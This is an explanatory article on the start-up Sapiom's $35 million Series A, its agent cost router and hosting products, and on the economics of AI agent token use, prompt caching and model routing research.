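# Sapiom's $35 million Series A and how it cuts the cost of running AI agents

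## What Sapiom is and what it announced in August 2026

Sapiom is a San Francisco company whose software connects AI agents to the models and paid services they use. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. On 5 August 2026, Sapiom announced a $35 million Series A, usually the first large round a start-up raises after its seed money. The venture fund Dragonfly led the round, and its partner Haseeb Qureshi was to join Sapiom's board. In its press release, Sapiom (2026) put its total funding at $50 million and launched three products. The most prominent was a router, software that decides which AI model answers each request.

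The release names Accel, Gradient, Coinbase Ventures, Operator Collective, Formus Capital and VanEck Ventures as participants, and lists Okta Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and Array Ventures separately as existing investors. This understates how many investors were returning. *Sapiom Raises $15.75M to Give AI Agents Trusted Access*, published by founder and chief executive Ilan Zerbib (2026) at the time of the February seed round, lists nine of those ten as backers. Only Dragonfly and VanEck were new. Anthropic's participation is surprising because Sapiom's router steers work away from expensive models of the kind Anthropic sells.

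Sapiom did not disclose its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), covered the round the day it was announced in *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* and did not give a valuation either. Without one, outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $35 million bought.

### One refund, step by step

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. For example, a shopper writes to an online store that her parcel is a week late and she wants a refund. The store's agent sends her message to the model to classify the complaint. That request and its reply are one model call. The agent then looks up the order and makes a second call, sending the model the courier's record to determine whether the store's rules allow a refund. A third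 call drafts a text message to tell her the money is on its way, and the agent pays a phone service to send it. The whole sequence, from reading the complaint to sending the text, is one run.

Model providers charge for calls by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. A 150-word complaint is about 200 tokens, and the store pays for them again each time the agent includes the complaint in a call. The store is paying for inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. The developer has already paid for training, the much longer process that created the model.

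The store can also choose its model. A frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive on the market, would handle all three calls. But recognising a complaint about a late parcel is easy, and a cheaper open-weight model might do it just as well. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own hardware, subject to a licence. Deciding on the refund may be harder, particularly if the courier's record contradicts the customer. Sapiom's August products are based on the idea that a business should choose a model for each call, whereas most now pick one during development and keep it.

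### From payments to model costs

Before Sapiom, Zerbib was a founder of Earny, whose software automatically found price drops and secured refunds for shoppers. After Earny's sale in 2021, he spent nearly five years leading payments engineering at the e-commerce company Shopify. He told *Founders in Focus*, Okta's interview series on companies its venture arm has backed, that he had scaled Shopify's checkout service, Shop Pay, to more than $100 billion in sales and built another product, Shop Cash, from scratch. In the post that Sapiom (2026) published alongside the August release, he said that in both jobs he was limited by financial systems designed on the assumption that a person is present to approve things.

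He founded Sapiom in about September 2025. Gradient, an Alphabet venture fund, invested almost immediately. According to Gradient's *Investing in Sapiom* (2026), it backed him at the pre-seed stage, when he was working alone and had left Shopify only weeks before.

The seed round followed in early February 2026, led by Accel. Zerbib said then that it was $15.75 million. By August the company was calling it $15 million, and most coverage repeated that figure. The difference appears to be rounding. With the exact amount, the seed round and Series A total $50.75 million. Gradient did not say how much it invested at the pre-seed stage, so it is unclear whether the $50 million total includes that money.

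In February, Sapiom sold a way for agents to pay for things. Zerbib argued that an agent could write code but could not buy the computing power to run it, because opening an account and entering a card number required a human. Sapiom offered developers one connection through which their agents could use many paid services, each billed by use, within budgets the developers set. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sapiom reels in $15.75M to equip AI agents with payment features* (2026), those services included web search and access to more than 400 AI models.

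Sapiom's catalogue included models from the start, as one of many things to buy. Gradient described a more general form of routing in February, when it wrote that Sapiom could help agents choose among competing suppliers based on reliability, performance, cost and the customer's own rules. The August router uses much the same reasoning to choose among the companies and machines that run AI models.

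Sapiom had already begun to describe itself more broadly by June, when it bought Fewsats, a small maker of payment software for agents. In *Sapiom Acquires Fewsats to Accelerate the Execution Engine for AI*, Zerbib (2026) described Sapiom as an "execution platform for agents in production" and mentioned "dynamic routing" among its services, but he still called payments the last barrier between an agent that can think and one that can act. Two months later, in its press release, the company named cost as the first barrier it was addressing.

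Zerbib says Sapiom made the shift because customers showed him a bigger problem. One Sapiom customer was running 34,000 agents every day, and paying for services was a small part of its team's trouble. The team also had to restart agents after failures, limit what each one could reach and track spending. Elsewhere in the August post, he describes a customer with thousands of agents that wanted to know how many had run the previous day and what they had cost. Its team could produce only a total, $12,000, and didn't know which agents had spent it or how much had gone to retrying a step that kept failing. That customer later moved to Sapiom, which says it has helped cut the customer's monthly inference bill from about $1.2 million to about $100,000.

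A founder wrote this account to announce a financing, and it makes the change of direction sound more inevitable than it probably was, but it fits the order of events. Sapiom was already an intermediary between agents and the services they bought, so it would have seen model calls among the purchases and could record their cost with the rest.

### Router, Agent Studio and Runtime

Router sends each model call from a customer's agent to the permitted model it rates most efficient for that request. Teams whose software already uses the standard OpenAI or Anthropic format can connect by changing two lines of code: the address that calls go to and the key that identifies the account. *Reduce your agent costs in minutes*, Sapiom's August product page, roughly assigns simple tasks to an efficient model, moderate tasks to a mid-tier model and hard tasks to a frontier model.

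Agent Studio is a free tool for building agents. Developers write, test and inspect an agent on their own machines, alongside their existing code, and then deploy it with one command. Nevermined, a competing payments company, points out in its *Sapiom Review* (2026) that projects must be written in the programming language TypeScript.

Runtime is the service that runs finished agents on infrastructure Sapiom manages. It stores their memory, starts them on schedule and retries steps that fail. Sapiom charges by the run. Under the launch terms in Sapiom's *Build free. Pay when you scale*, developers who signed up by the end of August got 50 free runs a day, and those who signed up later got ten. Further runs cost $1 each. A $200 monthly plan included 2,000 runs and halved the price of extra ones. Many of the outside services an agent uses in production, such as web search, cost extra.

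A customer can use Router alone and leave its agents where they are, and Zerbib says most teams start this way. That makes Router the easiest of the three to try. It is also the easiest to stop using, because undoing the change means restoring the same two lines.

### How much customers use it

In August, Sapiom reported more than 270 million transactions on its platform since its launch six months earlier. It also gave a daily figure of more than 100,000, but its own documents differ on whether this counts agents or agent runs. The press release on its website says "more than 100,000 agents running daily", while Zerbib's post of the same date says more than 100,000 agent runs per day. PYMNTS's *Sapiom Secures $35 Million to Help Companies Control AI Agent Costs* (2026) also attributes the second wording to the press release, citing the Business Wire copy, so the release may have circulated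 in two versions.

The number of agents running daily can be much smaller than the number of daily runs. The store's refund agent might run 500 times on a busy day, once for each complaint, and 200 agents like it would produce 100,000 runs. If each business instead started a separate agent for each client and ran it once a day, the two counts would match. The figure for runs is the safer one to rely on, because 100,000 agents running daily would produce at least 100,000 runs, but far fewer agents could produce as many.

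If the number is a count of agents, the customer with 34,000 of them would account for about a third of the total, assuming it still has that many. Sapiom would then depend heavily on one customer, even though Albergotti reports that it has a few thousand.

The transaction count is even harder to interpret because Sapiom did not define a transaction in either announcement. Spread evenly over six months, 270 million transactions is about 1.5 million a day, or 15 for every run at the August rate. That many would make sense if each model call, search and text message counts separately, but much less sense if a transaction is a payment in the everyday sense. The count also does not measure how much money passed through the platform.

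Some press coverage also confused the dates behind these figures. The Next Web's *A startup that slashes AI agent bills just raised $35M* says the round came 11 months after the company "launched", then a paragraph later says the launch was six months before the round. Sapiom was founded 11 months before the round and launched in February 2026, when it announced its seed funding. The 270 million transactions are counted from the launch.

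### The return of payments in the autumn

In August Zerbib called Sapiom "production infrastructure for AI agents", but by October the company was describing itself differently. Its October company page, *Payment infrastructure for a world of agents*, is about AI products that buy things on people's behalf. Customers decide what an agent may buy and when a purchase needs their approval, and Sapiom keeps the request, the approval and the merchant's response in one record. The page doesn't mention Router or the cost of models.

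Sapiom uses similar language on two undated pages. Both mention the August financing, so their wording dates from after the round. Sapiom's home page, *Financial infrastructure for AI agents*, invites customers to connect a card and let agents pay for anything from online purchases to the use of other companies' software. Its recruiting page, *Build how agents pay*, describes the task as turning what a customer wants into a completed purchase.

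Sapiom's emphasis has plainly changed. It is harder to tell whether its business has too, and the company's descriptions of itself are a poor guide because it revises them freely. Zerbib's seed announcement in February was about giving agents "trusted access to the API economy", meaning paid services that one program can call from another. In September the company's blog, *Notes from the execution layer*, listed the same round as money raised "to build the infrastructure agents run on", a description updated to match the newer products.

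Nevermined found Router, Agent Studio and Runtime all on offer on 28 August, which is the latest dated account of the three on sale together. In September, Sapiom was still telling readers of its blog to start in Agent Studio. It also published a letter there about three weeks of customer calls and "where the platform goes next", which suggests that plans were under review. Sapiom is again presenting itself first as a payments company, as it did in February. The October page contains no notice that Sapiom has withdrawn any of the three products, but it is unconfirmed whether the company still accepts new customers for Router.

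## How an AI agent runs up its bill

Sapiom designed Router to cut what agents spend on models. That spending is high mainly because an agent has to resend the same text with each call, since the model keeps nothing in memory between calls. When the store's refund agent makes its third call, it sends the shopper's complaint for the third time, along with its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the courier's record and the model's earlier replies. This text is the agent's context, and the provider charges for all of it on every call.

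A chatbot also re-sends its conversation, but it waits for a person to type between calls, and most conversations end after a few exchanges. An agent can make dozens or hundreds of calls without waiting, and its tools often return far more text than a person would type, such as a long file or the log of a failed software test.

### Adding up the re-sent text

Suppose a run takes n steps, with one model call in each. The first call sends c tokens, and every step adds d tokens to the context. The second call then sends c + d tokens, the third sends c + 2d, and the last sends c + (n − 1)d. The starting context goes out n times, which comes to nc tokens. The text added in the first step goes out again in each of the n − 1 later calls, the text added in the second step goes out n − 2 times, and so on down to one. Those numbers add up to n(n − 1)/2, so:

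total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step would send a total of 2.95 million tokens over 50 steps. The starting context accounts for 500,000 of them and the added text for 2.45 million. The last call contains everything sent during the run and is 108,000 tokens long, so the agent would send each of those tokens an average of 27 times.

The second term grows with the square of n, so long runs are disproportionately expensive. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the total to 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many. A chat of five exchanges that starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 500 each time sends only 10,000 tokens in total.

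### Prompt caching

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the frontier model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the full input price, the 2.95 million tokens in the example cost $23.60. If the model writes 500 tokens in each step, its 25,000 output tokens add $1.00.

Few developers need to pay that much, because providers discount text that the same model has recently processed. A model must process every token of its input before it can reply. With prompt caching, the provider briefly stores the results of that processing and reuses them if the next call begins with the same text. This suits agents, since each call usually repeats the previous one and adds something at the end.

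Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading stored text costs 0.025 times the input price on Fable 5.2, or 20 cents per million tokens. In the example, the agent stores each of the 108,000 tokens once and reads the other 2.84 million from the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices for a competing frontier model: $12.50 per million tokens to store text, $1 to read it and $50 for output.

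| Part of the 50-step run | Tokens | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, caching | GPT-6 Astra, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent for the first time | 108,000 | $0.86 | $1.08 | $1.35 |
| Text sent again | 2,842,000 | $22.74 | $0.57 | $2.84 |
| Output | 25,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | $24.60 | $2.65 | $5.44 |

Caching cuts the cost of the Fable run by 89%. Astra's prices for ordinary input and output are 25% higher than Fable's, but the cached run costs about twice as much on Astra because its cache reads cost five times as much as Fable's.

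The discount is easy to lose. If the agent waits ten minutes for a manager's approval before its last call, the five-minute cache expires and the agent has to store all 108,000 tokens again. That pause adds about $1.04 to a $2.65 run. Changing the beginning of the context has a similar effect. So does switching models partway through, which is a problem for any router.

OpenAI also doubles Astra's input and cache prices for calls with more than 272,000 input tokens. The agent in the example would reach that threshold at its 133rd step.

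### Reasoning, retries, tools and people

Many models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. Providers bill these tokens as output, though customers often cannot see them in full. If Fable wrote 1,500 reasoning tokens in each of the 50 steps, they would add $3.00, more than the rest of the cached run cost.

Developers can usually adjust how much a model reasons through an effort setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at different settings on the same tasks. On coding tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, even though low effort was enough. Longer reasoning caused only part of the increase. The average number of calls also rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and each additional call included the growing context.

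Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks it solved at every setting, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so chance may have affected individual results. But costs rose with effort across several models and benchmarks.

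Models also differ in how much they reason, so list prices are a poor guide to what a model will cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) compared the actual cost of eight models on nine sets of questions. In 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost $643 for the full set of questions, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. These were single questions rather than multi-step tasks, so the difference came from how much the models wrote.

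Retrying a failed step at the end of the 50-step run adds about six cents to the bill with caching, or about 90 cents without it. If the run crashes and has to start from the beginning, the developer pays for all of it again.

Tools have their own charges. In early 2026, Anthropic charged one cent per web search and, after 50 free hours a day, five cents an hour for an environment where the model could run code. These charges are small compared with the cost of the model calls. Hosting an agent may add a larger charge. Sapiom charges $1 for each Runtime run beyond the free allowance, which is more than a third of the $2.65 in the example.

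Staff time can cost more than any of this. An employee paid $30 an hour who spends three minutes checking a refund costs the store $1.50.

### Cost per completed task

A business wants finished work, so the useful figure is the cost per completed task. This is total spending, including failures and retries, divided by the number of tasks done correctly. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 35 millions de dollars, SAPIOM veut devenir le contrôleur de gestion* (2026) recommends this measure and counts tools, human checks and errors among the costs.

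Suppose the store receives 1,000 refund requests. An expensive model costs $1.00 per run and gets 95% of them right. A cheap model costs 20 cents and gets 60% right. The fivefold price difference is realistic, since OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Astra's rates for input, cached input and output. Counting only model spending, each correct refund costs 33 cents with the cheap model and $1.05 with the expensive one. The cheap model would still cost less per correct refund if it got just over 19% of the requests right.

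The expensive model becomes cheaper per correct refund once the store pays an employee $1.50 to check each run. The store then spends $2,500 on 950 correct refunds with the expensive model, or $2.63 each, and $1,700 on 600 with the cheap one, or $2.83 each. If staff also finish the failed cases by hand at $5 apiece, the figures rise to $2.75 and $3.70 per refund. The cheap model's price barely affects these totals because employees' time is now the store's main expense.

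A weaker model may also take more steps. In *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026), Tomás Hernando Kofman, chief executive of the routing company Not Diamond, warned that a badly chosen small model can be expensive because it takes longer to do the same work. By the formula, if Sol needed 125 steps for the job that Astra finishes in 50, it would send 16.75 million input tokens, which would cost $33.50 without caching, against $29.50 for Astra. With caching and output included, Sol's run would cost about $4.57 and Astra's $5.44, assuming that OpenAI prices cache storage for Sol in the same proportion. A model at a fifth of the price would then save the developer only 16%.

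### What researchers have measured

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies of agents' token use. Eight models, all released in 2025, attempted each of 500 real software problems four times. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a model answering a single coding question. The main reason was re-sent context. Its growth is quadratic when each step adds a steady amount of new text, as in the formula above, though the paper calls it exponential.

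Costs also varied when the same model repeated the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy improved slightly between the cheapest run and the next, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also tended to use more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, probably because they had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop.

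This makes budgeting difficult. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use in advance, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. A trial run gives a better estimate. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks, varying the instructions and the effort setting. After one 11-cent trial run on a new task, he could predict the task's cost under other settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. He used only five tasks, though, and the model solved four of them almost every time.

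Researchers disagree about which tokens account for most of the cost. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) analysed 2,848 runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that storing text in the cache and reading it back made up about 87% of the cost they could reconstruct. Bai and colleagues likewise found that cache reads were the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Smékal's runs, however, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost.

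Different prices explain much of this. Weinberger and Hozez's reconstruction used a cache-read price of a tenth of the input price, which Anthropic still charges for most of its older models. At that rate, cache reads would make up about half the cost of the 50-step run. At Fable 5.2's lower rate, they make up about a fifth, and output accounts for a larger share. Developers therefore need to check their own bills to see where their money goes, since the older measurements may not apply to the model they use.

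The studies more consistently show that taking fewer steps saves money. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, tested software that shortens the text tools return to an agent. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of that text, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes lacked information they needed and made extra calls to find it. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared coding agents limited to shell commands with agents that worked through Python, and found that Python saved money mainly by letting agents finish in fewer calls.

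*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains through five weeks of everyday work. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. The ratio in the 50-step example is lower, at 118 to one, so the example does not exaggerate how much of an agent's traffic is input. An engineer near the top of the range used 71 times as many tokens as one near the bottom. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (saved code changes), the study's measure of output.

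The other tokens were not necessarily wasted, because many employees also used agents for research and planning, which produce no commits. But a company cannot tell from a large token bill how much work it has paid for. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies trying to save money trim and cache context and send routine calls to cheaper models, as Router does, before limiting how much engineers may use.

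### How companies have reacted

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Albergotti reports that in May the company's chief operating officer called this kind of spending "harder to justify" than Uber had thought. Agarwal and colleagues quote the same executive as saying that the link between token spending and the features Uber shipped "is not there yet". McKinsey Quarterly describes other companies that used up a year's AI budget within months and had to renegotiate contracts or find emergency funding.

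Goldman's article, published in *Fortune* four days after Sapiom announced its round, cites a survey in which 62% of organisations said an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision in the past year. She does not name the survey, but CFO Dive attributes the same figures to Mavvrik, which sells AI cost management, and the research firm Benchmarkit. The two companies released the results in late July 2026. Mavvrik profits when companies worry about AI costs, and respondents could interpret "materially altered" in many ways.

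According to the headline of Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), 40% of companies escalated surprise costs and one in four cancelled a programme. Goldman and CFO Dive both present these figures as shares of the 62% that had a surprise, and they describe the second group as having delayed or cancelled an initiative. If so, about 25% of all the organisations surveyed took surprise costs to their boards and about 16% delayed or cancelled an initiative.

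In the same survey, 43% of companies named token costs as a top source of unexpected AI spending. Only 11% said they could forecast their AI spending to within 10%, down from 15% in 2025, which is unsurprising given how much identical runs can differ.

Harness, a software vendor, surveyed 700 engineering leaders and practitioners for its *2026 State of AI in FinOps* (2026) and found that a fifth of enterprises spent $1 million a month on AI. Sapiom says one customer was paying roughly that much before switching models.

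Many companies cannot yet say what they get for this money. In June 2026, KPMG surveyed more than 2,100 senior executives, and Albergotti reports that only 7% could point to established returns from AI. According to FW.MEDIA, 42% had only partial visibility of their AI spending. KPMG's *How AI running costs are shaping business decisions* (2026) reports that 15% of businesses with full visibility of their operating costs had established returns, compared with 3% of those without it. KPMG cautions that visibility does not create value by itself. Well-run companies may be better at both tracking costs and using AI, and a company that doesn't track its costs would struggle to establish a return even if it had one.

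The research firm Forrester predicted that enterprises would postpone a quarter of their planned AI spending to 2027. Gartner's *Rein in AI spend* (2026) predicts that AI spending will more than double to $5.6 trillion by 2030. Both could be right, since companies can delay some projects while their total spending grows.

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs or unclear business value. Vendors such as the IT services firm CEI America now repeat the figure in their marketing. The deadline is still more than a year away, though people often quote the forecast as if the cancellations had already happened.

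Later reports show both growth in agent use and setbacks to AI initiatives. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of company AI use (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI, reported by CFO Dive, 27% of respondents said that poorly governed AI use had led to delayed or cancelled initiatives.

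Neither survey tracks a group of agent projects from start to finish, so neither gives a cancellation rate to compare with Gartner's 40%. A company that abandons three pilots and expands a fourth could count as both cancelling projects and scaling up agents.

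## How a router chooses a model for each call

Before any model classifies the shopper's complaint, a router has to estimate how well each available model would do it and what the answer would cost. The simplest rule is then to pick the cheapest model that is likely enough to be right. If q(m) is the predicted probability that model m answers this call correctly, c(m) is its expected cost and τ is the lowest acceptable probability, the router picks:

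the allowed model with the lowest c(m), among those with q(m) ≥ τ

The model has to be an allowed one because a company may rule some out in advance, for example for legal reasons. Another version of the rule gives cost a weight, λ, and picks:

the allowed model with the highest q(m) − λc(m)

*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form to choose between a weak and a strong model for programming tasks. The weight, λ, sets how much a correct answer is worth. Suppose a frontier model costs 5 cents and has a 95% chance of being correct, while a cheap model costs 1 cent and has an 88% chance. If a correct answer is worth $1, λ is 1 and the frontier model scores higher, 0.90 to 0.87. If it is worth 50 cents, λ is 2 and the cheap model scores higher, 0.86 to 0.85.

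The two rules make the same choices when the frontier model's quality and the price gap are the same on every call. In the example, with λ at 2, the weighted rule picks the cheap model whenever its predicted quality is at least 87%, so it works as a threshold. On real traffic, the frontier model's quality and the price gap vary, so the rules can disagree. If no model reaches the threshold on a very hard call, the router needs a default, such as the model most likely to be right. The weighted rule may pick the cheap model for the same call because paying more would hardly help.

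The best router also depends on how much weight is given to cost relative to quality. *LLMRouter* (2026) ranked eleven routers on general language tasks. RouterDC came first when only quality counted and tenth when cost counted most.

### Fixed rules

A developer can write the routing rules by hand. For the refund agent, the rules could send the complaint and the text message to a cheap model and the refund decision to a frontier model. Such rules cost nothing to run, and anyone can read them. But they send every refund decision to the frontier model, including the many easy ones.

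Rules based only on the size of a request do worse. *Switchcraft*, a Microsoft study (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), tested three of them on 9,746 requests that called for a tool. The most accurate rule chose a model by the number of turns in the conversation. It got 76.1% of requests right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, but it cost 25% more.

### Classifiers trained on past results

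Switchcraft is a classifier, a language model trained to predict which of eight models will handle a request correctly. It has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. To train it, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues collected about 97,000 requests from five public tests of tool use and sent each one to all eight models. They marked each answer right or wrong by comparing the tool call with a reference, then trained the classifier on most of these results.

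For each new request, the classifier estimates each model's probability of success. Switchcraft keeps the models that reach 90% and picks the one that has cost least on past requests, since a model with a low list price can still cost more if it writes longer responses. If no model reaches 90%, Switchcraft picks the one most likely to succeed, unless all eight seem likely to fail. In that case, it returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification.

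| Method | Correct answers | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano for everything | 67.8% | $290 |
| Rule based on input length | 67.1% | $580 |
| Switchcraft, low budget | 76.7% | $1,980 |
| Switchcraft, standard budget | 78.3% | $2,750 |
| Switchcraft, accuracy first | 79.8% | $4,360 |
| GPT-5.3-chat for everything | 75.6% | $6,620 |
| Rule based on number of turns | 76.1% | $8,260 |

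The standard version was more accurate than GPT-5.3-chat and cost 59% less. Part of the saving came from the 9% of requests it returned unanswered, which cost nothing in the test. If the agent sent those requests to GPT-5.3-chat at its average price, the saving would fall to about 50%.

The threshold mattered as much as the classifier. Using its raw probabilities and a 50% threshold, the same classifier got only 73.3% of requests right, fewer than GPT-5.3-chat alone. Correcting the probabilities to match real success rates and tuning the threshold raised this to 77.9%.

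A classifier this small adds little cost or delay. It made 99% of its decisions within 17 milliseconds, for at most $1.57 per million decisions. Collecting the training results cost about $2,300, which the savings would repay after some 600,000 requests. Keeping it current is a larger burden, because Switchcraft needs retraining whenever its list of models changes. GPT-6 Luna was released too late for the list, so Switchcraft could not send it the easy requests. Luna cost 6.6 times less than Switchcraft and was 4.5 points less accurate.

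Classifiers can also lose their advantage over simpler methods on unfamiliar work. On a sixth test that Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues had kept out of training, Switchcraft still matched the best single models at a fifth of the cost or less. But a much simpler method did equally well by looking up the ten most similar past requests and choosing the cheapest model that had handled them all. Switchcraft also recognised only 3% of the requests that no model could answer, down from 57%.

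### Cascades

A cascade avoids predicting quality in advance. It sends the call to a cheap model, checks the answer, and passes the call to an expensive model if the answer fails. Let c1 be the cost of the cheap model, c2 the cost of the expensive one, k the cost of the check and a the share of cheap answers that the check accepts. Then:

expected cost = c1 + (1 − a)c2 + k

The cascade saves money if a is greater than (c1 + k)/c2.

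In the earlier example, the store's two models cost 20 cents and $1.00 per run and got 60% and 95% of refunds right. If an automatic check costs 5 cents and accepts 60% of the cheap runs, and the rest go to the expensive model, the average cost is $0.20 + $0.40 + $0.05 = $0.65. That is 35% less than using the expensive model for everything. The store would break even if the check accepted only 25%.

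Accuracy depends on which runs the check accepts. Suppose that out of 100 cheap runs it accepts 55 of the 60 correct ones and 5 of the 40 wrong ones. The other 40 requests go to the expensive model, which might get only 36 right because they are harder than average. The store ends up with 91 correct refunds instead of 95, at 71 cents each instead of $1.05.

An expensive check can make a cascade cost more than using the expensive model from the start. If an employee checks every run for $1.50, the cascade costs $2.70 per request, because the store pays for two checks whenever it escalates. Using only the expensive model and checking once costs $2.50. The check must also come before the agent acts, since a second model cannot easily reverse a refund that the first has already paid.

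A cascade can switch to the strong model before the cheap one finishes. In Son and colleagues' version, the cheap model works on a programming task for a few steps, and a second, trained model uses those steps to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. If it predicts failure, the strong model starts again from the original task, without the earlier attempt, because strong models tend to repeat a weak model's mistakes when given its reasoning.

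The possible savings were large. On 500 tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 62.4% for a total of $22.60 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391.30, so each of the 40 extra solutions cost about $9.20. Son and colleagues scored routers on a scale where 1 means matching the strong model's results at the cheap model's cost. On 100 held-out tasks, the router scored 0.78 after reading two steps and 0.63 when it saw only the task description. On tasks from code repositories it hadn't seen before, reading the first steps barely helped when DeepSeek was the cheap model and lowered the score when GPT-5 mini was.

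### How an evaluation supplies the estimates

All these methods depend on knowing how often each model is right on the customer's own work, which an evaluation measures. The store could take 1,000 logged calls, each with the full context the agent sent, and replay them on every candidate model, with the tools disconnected so that no refund is issued twice. It would then score each answer and record its cost. For complaints, it could compare the model's category with the one an employee chose. Text messages have no single right answer, so a person or another model has to grade them.

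The store would use half of the calls to set the threshold. A higher threshold sends more calls to the frontier model, which raises both accuracy and cost, as in the three Switchcraft rows of the table. The store would pick the cheapest setting that meets its target and test it on the other half, because a threshold tends to look better on the calls used to choose it. The result is still approximate. If a model gets 95% of 500 calls right, its true accuracy is probably between 93% and 97%.

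An evaluation can show whether a better model makes any difference. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of the routing company OpenRouter, told Goldman that many tasks are already "intelligence-saturated", meaning the newest model does them no better than an older one.

The scores used to train a router can be badly wrong. When Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues graded GPT-5.3-chat's answers with a widely used automatic checker, it accepted 35%. Their corrected checker accepted 86% of the same answers. The old one had rejected tool calls for harmless differences, such as listing items in another order or leaving out a setting that already had the right default, so a router trained on its scores would have learned mostly about formatting.

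Models are also inconsistent. When the same researchers repeated requests 20 times with an earlier set of models, between 10% and 22% of each model's results changed at least once.

Replay has a deeper weakness for agents, because each logged call contains the history that the original model produced, and a cheaper model would have produced a different history. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues therefore also ran the models in simulated environments, where each tool call changed what came next. GPT-5.4 got 77.3% of turns right in these simulations and Switchcraft got 72.7%, although Switchcraft had been ahead on the full set of replayed requests. GPT-5.4 cost 3.8 times as much as Switchcraft.

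### From FrugalGPT to routing benchmarks

Most of this research builds on two papers. *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, introduced the cost-saving cascade, which tries models from cheap to expensive until one gives an answer that seems reliable enough. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Ong and colleagues, trained a router to choose between a weak and a strong model, using data on which answers people preferred. Both methods were designed for separate questions, where the choice of model for one question does not affect the next.

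Later comparisons found smaller savings than individual papers often report. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested routers under the same conditions, and its cost tests used 13 leading models and about 12,000 prompts. GPT-5 was the most accurate single model. The best router matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several others, including FrugalGPT's cascade, could not match it at any setting. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

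*RouterArena* (2025) found that most routers relied too heavily on the strongest model and saved little. Two of the routers cut costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

In a separate test of 20 small models, Li and colleagues found that sophisticated routing methods did not clearly help. The leading routers performed about equally well, including one that simply grouped similar questions. Their results were all close to those from sending every question on a subject to the model that was best at that subject. This suggests that a developer who knows what each call is for can get much of the benefit from fixed rules. The routers did worst on questions that few models could answer, where good routing would have helped most. When no more than three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the best routers chose one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

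### Why agents are harder to route

An agent's calls depend on one another. If the refund agent's first call files a late parcel under "damaged goods", the second call applies the wrong rules, however good its model is. *AgentRouter* (2026) therefore sets a minimum quality for the whole run and minimises the total cost of its steps. A weak answer worsens the context for the next call, so a run's quality is not the sum of its steps' quality.

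Small differences in reliability compound over a long run. If a single mistake ruined a 50-step run, a model that got 99% of steps right would finish 61% of runs, and one that got 97% right would finish 22%. Real agents do better because they can notice a failed tool call and try again. In Switchcraft's simulations, 12% to 45% of successful turns included such a recovery, depending on the model.

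One solution is to predict how the run will end. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a router on 29,693 recorded runs, many of which used a randomly chosen model at each step to show how different combinations worked out. At every step, the router picks the model it predicts will lead to the best final result. On ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, it scored 53.8 against GPT-5's 48.4 and cost 58.7% less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it answered 26.0% correctly against GPT-5's 25.1% and cost 43.4% less.

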